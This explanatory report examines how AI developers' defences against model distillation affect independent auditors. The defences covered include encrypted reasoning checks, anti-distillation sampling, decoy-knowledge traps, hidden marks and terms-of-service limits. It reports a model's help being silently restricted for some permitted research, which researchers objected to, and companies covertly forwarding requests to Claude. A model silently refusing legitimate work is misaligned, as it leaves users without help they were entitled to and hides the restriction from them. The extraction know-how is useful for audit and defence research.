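One of Anthropic's recent defences affects audits of long conversations. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude's interface returns its reasoning encrypted, and developers' software sends it back with each new message so that Claude can continue from it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 now reject a request if anyone has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before the reasoning. For several other recent models, this rule applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule because distillers often make such changes.

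The rule also disrupts legitimate software that shortens long conversations or changes the available tools partway through. Anthropic offers other ways to do both. It also lets developers continue without the affected reasoning, but the model may then produce many more tokens, which costs more.

An auditor might try to measure how much an early sentence in a conversation influences Claude's latest answer by deleting the sentence and asking for the answer again. Claude will now either reject the request or answer without its earlier reasoning. If it answers differently, the auditor can't tell whether the missing sentence or the missing reasoning caused the change. Audits that ask one question at a time avoid this problem.

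Repeating another team's audit has become harder too. On four recent models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. If a second team sends a saved conversation from an unlinked account, the interface drops the reasoning without returning an error. The team could easily mistake the resulting differences for a change in the model. Anthropic says it restricts reuse because shared transcripts can contain private information and because distillers move transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

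### Defences that change the data

Auditors can easily tell when a developer hides outputs, but some other defences give them a full set of answers that is less useful than it looks. The US agencies explicitly recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers.

#### Anti-distillation sampling

The original form of anti-distillation sampling makes a model more likely to choose tokens that make its text less useful for training a student model. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that this reduced a small Llama student's performance on school mathematics by about 38%, but also reduced the protected model's reasoning accuracy by over 19%.

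If a developer degraded every answer to deter distillation, an auditor's surrogate would learn from the same answers that users receive, so the audit would still describe the service. If the developer degraded only the answers given to suspected distillers, a wrongly flagged auditor would train a surrogate on answers that ordinary users never see, and might then report failures that the defence had caused. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes an attempt to make such changes hard to detect, so the auditor might not notice them by reading the answers.

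Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, propose a gentler version that keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and controls the random numbers instead. For example, an account's third question on a subject uses the same random numbers as every other account's third question on that subject. Each account still gets normal, independent answers, but answers pooled from many accounts repeat much of the same information. In the researchers' experiments, student models trained on pooled answers did worse at mathematics and programming.

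This wouldn't distort the data of an auditor who uses one account, but it could badly mislead a team that divided its work among ten colleagues' accounts. Suppose each colleague asks the same question 100 times, and the target answers yes 70% of the time. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. In the simplest version of the method, all ten accounts get the same 100 answers, so the true margin is about 9 points.

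The method could also undermine independent checks. Two teams that ask the same questions in the same order could get identical answers, including any that are unrepresentative by chance, and wrongly conclude that they had confirmed each other's results.

#### Decoy knowledge

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste a copier's queries. For each of several fields, they prepared 1,500 decoy topics that are true but nearly useless, such as the medical theory of the four humours. When a user's questions look like an extraction attempt, the system adds a sentence mentioning a decoy to its answers. A copier whose program picks its next questions from names in earlier answers will then ask about the decoy, and the answer will mention more decoys.

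The target was GPT-4.1 and the surrogate was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After 500 queries, the defence had reduced the surrogate's agreement with GPT-4.1 on medical exam questions from 62.3% to 54.1%. The defence had almost no effect on copiers who used a fixed list of questions.

None of the 8,242 ordinary questions in the test triggered the defence. Heavy users who asked long technical questions also mostly stayed below the threshold. But an auditor who uses active learning to save queries behaves much like the simulated copier, and the system cannot tell their motives apart. The auditor's answers would be true, but much of the budget would be wasted on irrelevant ones. The surrogate might also learn to bring up medieval medicine, which the auditor could mistake for a quirk of the target.

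#### Results across defences

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences in the benchmark that also compared extraction methods. Three detect suspicious queries, and three alter answers to make them less useful for training. Three put a hidden mark in the answers that can identify a model trained on them, and one checks whether a finished model was derived from the target.

The researchers found that the defences' effectiveness depended on the extraction method. The same altered answers might therefore ruin one auditor's surrogate but barely affect another's. The researchers don't combine the results into one score because the defences have different aims.

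Hidden marks may be the easiest defence for honest auditors to accept, because they let a developer trace a misused surrogate without deliberately making the surrogate a worse copy. But Diao and colleagues point out that most marking methods also change the model's output probabilities. An auditor who measures small differences in confidence should therefore ask whether the developer uses hidden marks.

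### Terms of service and safe harbours

An auditor who can collect a model's outputs may still not be allowed to train on them. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), a study of how hidden reasoning can leak, tested distillation only on open models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict reverse engineering, automated extraction of outputs, or training competing models. These restrictions have therefore limited what researchers know about closed models.

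It isn't always clear whether an auditor's surrogate counts as a competing model. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), forbid people to use its services to develop competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". An auditor could argue that a surrogate nobody sells doesn't compete with Claude, but Anthropic could reply that the clause covers any model. The essay calls the clause absurdly broad and says it could restrict any kind of AI research.

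LawAI, which studies law and AI, considers a trade-secret claim against distillation very unlikely to succeed under current US law, so breaking these terms is not necessarily theft. It thinks a developer would have a more serious case if the distiller used false identities or got around access limits, which could violate computer-fraud law. An auditor who is open about the work probably faces less legal risk, but the developer can still close the account and end the audit.

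A safe harbour would protect auditors from such consequences if they followed agreed rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed one for researchers who evaluate AI systems or try to make them misbehave. Developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research or suspend the researchers' accounts for it. A safe harbour for surrogate audits would also have to let auditors train on the answers and guarantee that they receive the same model as other users.

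Developers have good reason to want conditions in return for permission to collect outputs. They could require auditors to prove their identity, limit the number of queries, store the surrogate securely and delete it afterwards. The query limit would be the hardest to agree on, because an auditor looking for rare failures needs many queries. Auditors would also need protection against a developer withdrawing permission because it disliked the findings.

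### When the target changes during an audit

A surrogate imitates the model that produced its training data, which may not be the model the auditor meant to study. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that Fable's classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Anthropic told users when this happened, so an auditor could remove those answers from the training data. But the surrogate would then learn nothing about how Fable handles some of the most dangerous subjects.

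Anthropic also limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that Anthropic may also have kept the limits secret because a visible warning would tell attackers which of their attempts had failed.

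The essay also reports researchers' objections that much AI safety work resembles the development of advanced models, so safety researchers couldn't tell whether the limits applied to them, and that they couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see. An auditor also wouldn't have known which answers to remove. Anthropic soon reversed the decision and began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice.

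The answers an auditor collects sometimes come from another company's model. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anyone auditing Moonshot's Kimi models at the time may have trained a surrogate partly on Claude's answers.

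Ordinary updates can cause the same confusion. An auditor can look for them by repeating a fixed set of questions throughout the audit, but small changes are easy to miss. If an update lowers the target's probability of answering yes from 70% to 60%, an auditor who compares 100 answers from before the update with 100 from after it will miss the change about two times in three. With 400 answers from each period, the auditor will detect it about 85% of the time.

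The order of the queries matters too. Suppose an auditor sends every loan application from a man on Monday and every one from a woman on Tuesday, and the developer makes the model stricter overnight. The women will get fewer approvals even if the model treats both sexes alike. The auditor can keep an update from looking like discrimination by sending each man's application together with the matching woman's, and sending the pairs in random order.
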